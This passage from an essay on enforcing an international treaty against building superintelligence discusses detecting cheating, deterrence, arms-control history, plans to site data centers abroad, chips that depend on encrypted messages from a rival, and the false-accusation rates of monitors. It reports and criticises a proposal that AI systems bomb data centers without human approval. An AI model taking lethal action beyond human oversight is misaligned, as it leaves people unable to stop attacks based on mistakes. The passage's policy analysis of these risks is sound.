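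How much fear would help depends on what leaders are afraid of. A leader who is certain that superintelligence would kill everyone has nothing to gain by building it in secret. One who thinks it is dangerous but controllable, and suspects that a rival is cheating, may decide it is safer to build it first. Some Soviet officials may have thought this way about American germ weapons that did not exist. In a discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one commenter raised a harder case, in which both governments know an efficient method that either could use without the other noticing. Each would then have to hold back without being able to check that the other was doing the same.

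### Whether anyone would punish a violation

The risk of detection deters a government only if it expects the consequences to outweigh its gains, as Iklé (1960) argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*. The next year he asked, "After detection—what?", a question that Roberts (2001) still considered fundamental four decades later in *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”*. In October 1983, three months after a satellite photographed the Krasnoyarsk radar, President Reagan's national security adviser sent him a senator's article on Soviet cheating, with a covering memo titled "Soviet Violations of Arms Control Agreements: So What?" (Clark, 1983).

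The United States has publicly accused other states of violations, but it has had more trouble finding a response that worked. The Reagan administration denounced the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk for years, and later administrations accused North Korea and Russia. But North Korea ended the freeze on its plutonium program after Washington stopped its oil shipments, and Russia kept its missiles after the United States left the INF Treaty. This history supports only half of the argument made by the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research institute, that Washington is usually reluctant to call out violations or act on them because it wants to protect the arms control process.

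Military threats had more effect on Syria, which gave up most of its chemical arsenal in 2013 to avoid airstrikes. But the United States used force over treaty violations only against Iraq and Syria, which had no nuclear weapons, and never against the Soviet Union or Russia. China and the United States, the two most important parties to an AI treaty, could both retaliate with nuclear weapons. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute would answer that leaders would take greater risks to prevent human extinction. The historical cases can't settle this, because violations such as the Krasnoyarsk radar weren't seen as threats to human survival.

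The AI Futures Project tries to make enforcement less dangerous. Under its plan, the United States would build nearly all its data centers in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, so each could destroy the other's data centers without attacking its rival's home territory. Chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the rival country to keep running.

Forethought doubts that leaders would go through with destroying a cheater's data centers. If the United States cheated, China could destroy the American data centers and lose its own in return, or it could keep them and join the race. Fear of retaliation keeps a nuclear power from attacking, but here it would discourage China from punishing the cheater. Enforcement would require even more destruction over time, because the victim would also have to destroy the chip factories and robots that could rebuild the data centers.

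Forethought suggests, as one possible fix, letting highly reliable AI systems bomb data centers without human approval when they detect a violation. That would make the threat more believable, but nobody could stop an attack based on a mistake. In 2003 the United States had months to reconsider its evidence about Iraq and still went to war over weapons that did not exist.

Mistakes would be easy to make. A critic of the AI Futures Project's plan notes that radar can clearly show a missile launch, whereas leaders would have to learn of a dangerous advance in AI from experts who often disagree. Even in an honest country, inspectors could not account for every chip, and they might mistake the gap for evidence of cheating, as American analysts did with gaps in Iraq's records.

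Monitors that catch most cheaters can still make more false accusations than correct ones. Suppose that 10 out of 100 governments are cheating, and that monitors catch 8 of them but also wrongly accuse a tenth of the 90 honest ones. They would make 17 accusations, 9 of them false. Coe and Vaynman's model leaves out this danger because its monitors never accuse an innocent state. It also assumes that everyone learns at once when a cheater succeeds, which need not be true of a secret AI.

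Waiting for better proof would reduce these errors but give a violator more time. Daley suggests starting with penalties such as closer inspections or a loss of market access, along with a fast procedure for investigating suspicions. A government could also stop the chips for a few days by withholding the encrypted messages while inspectors investigated, then restart them if the accusation proved false. That would stop work only at declared data centers, because the chips at a hidden site would not depend on the messages.
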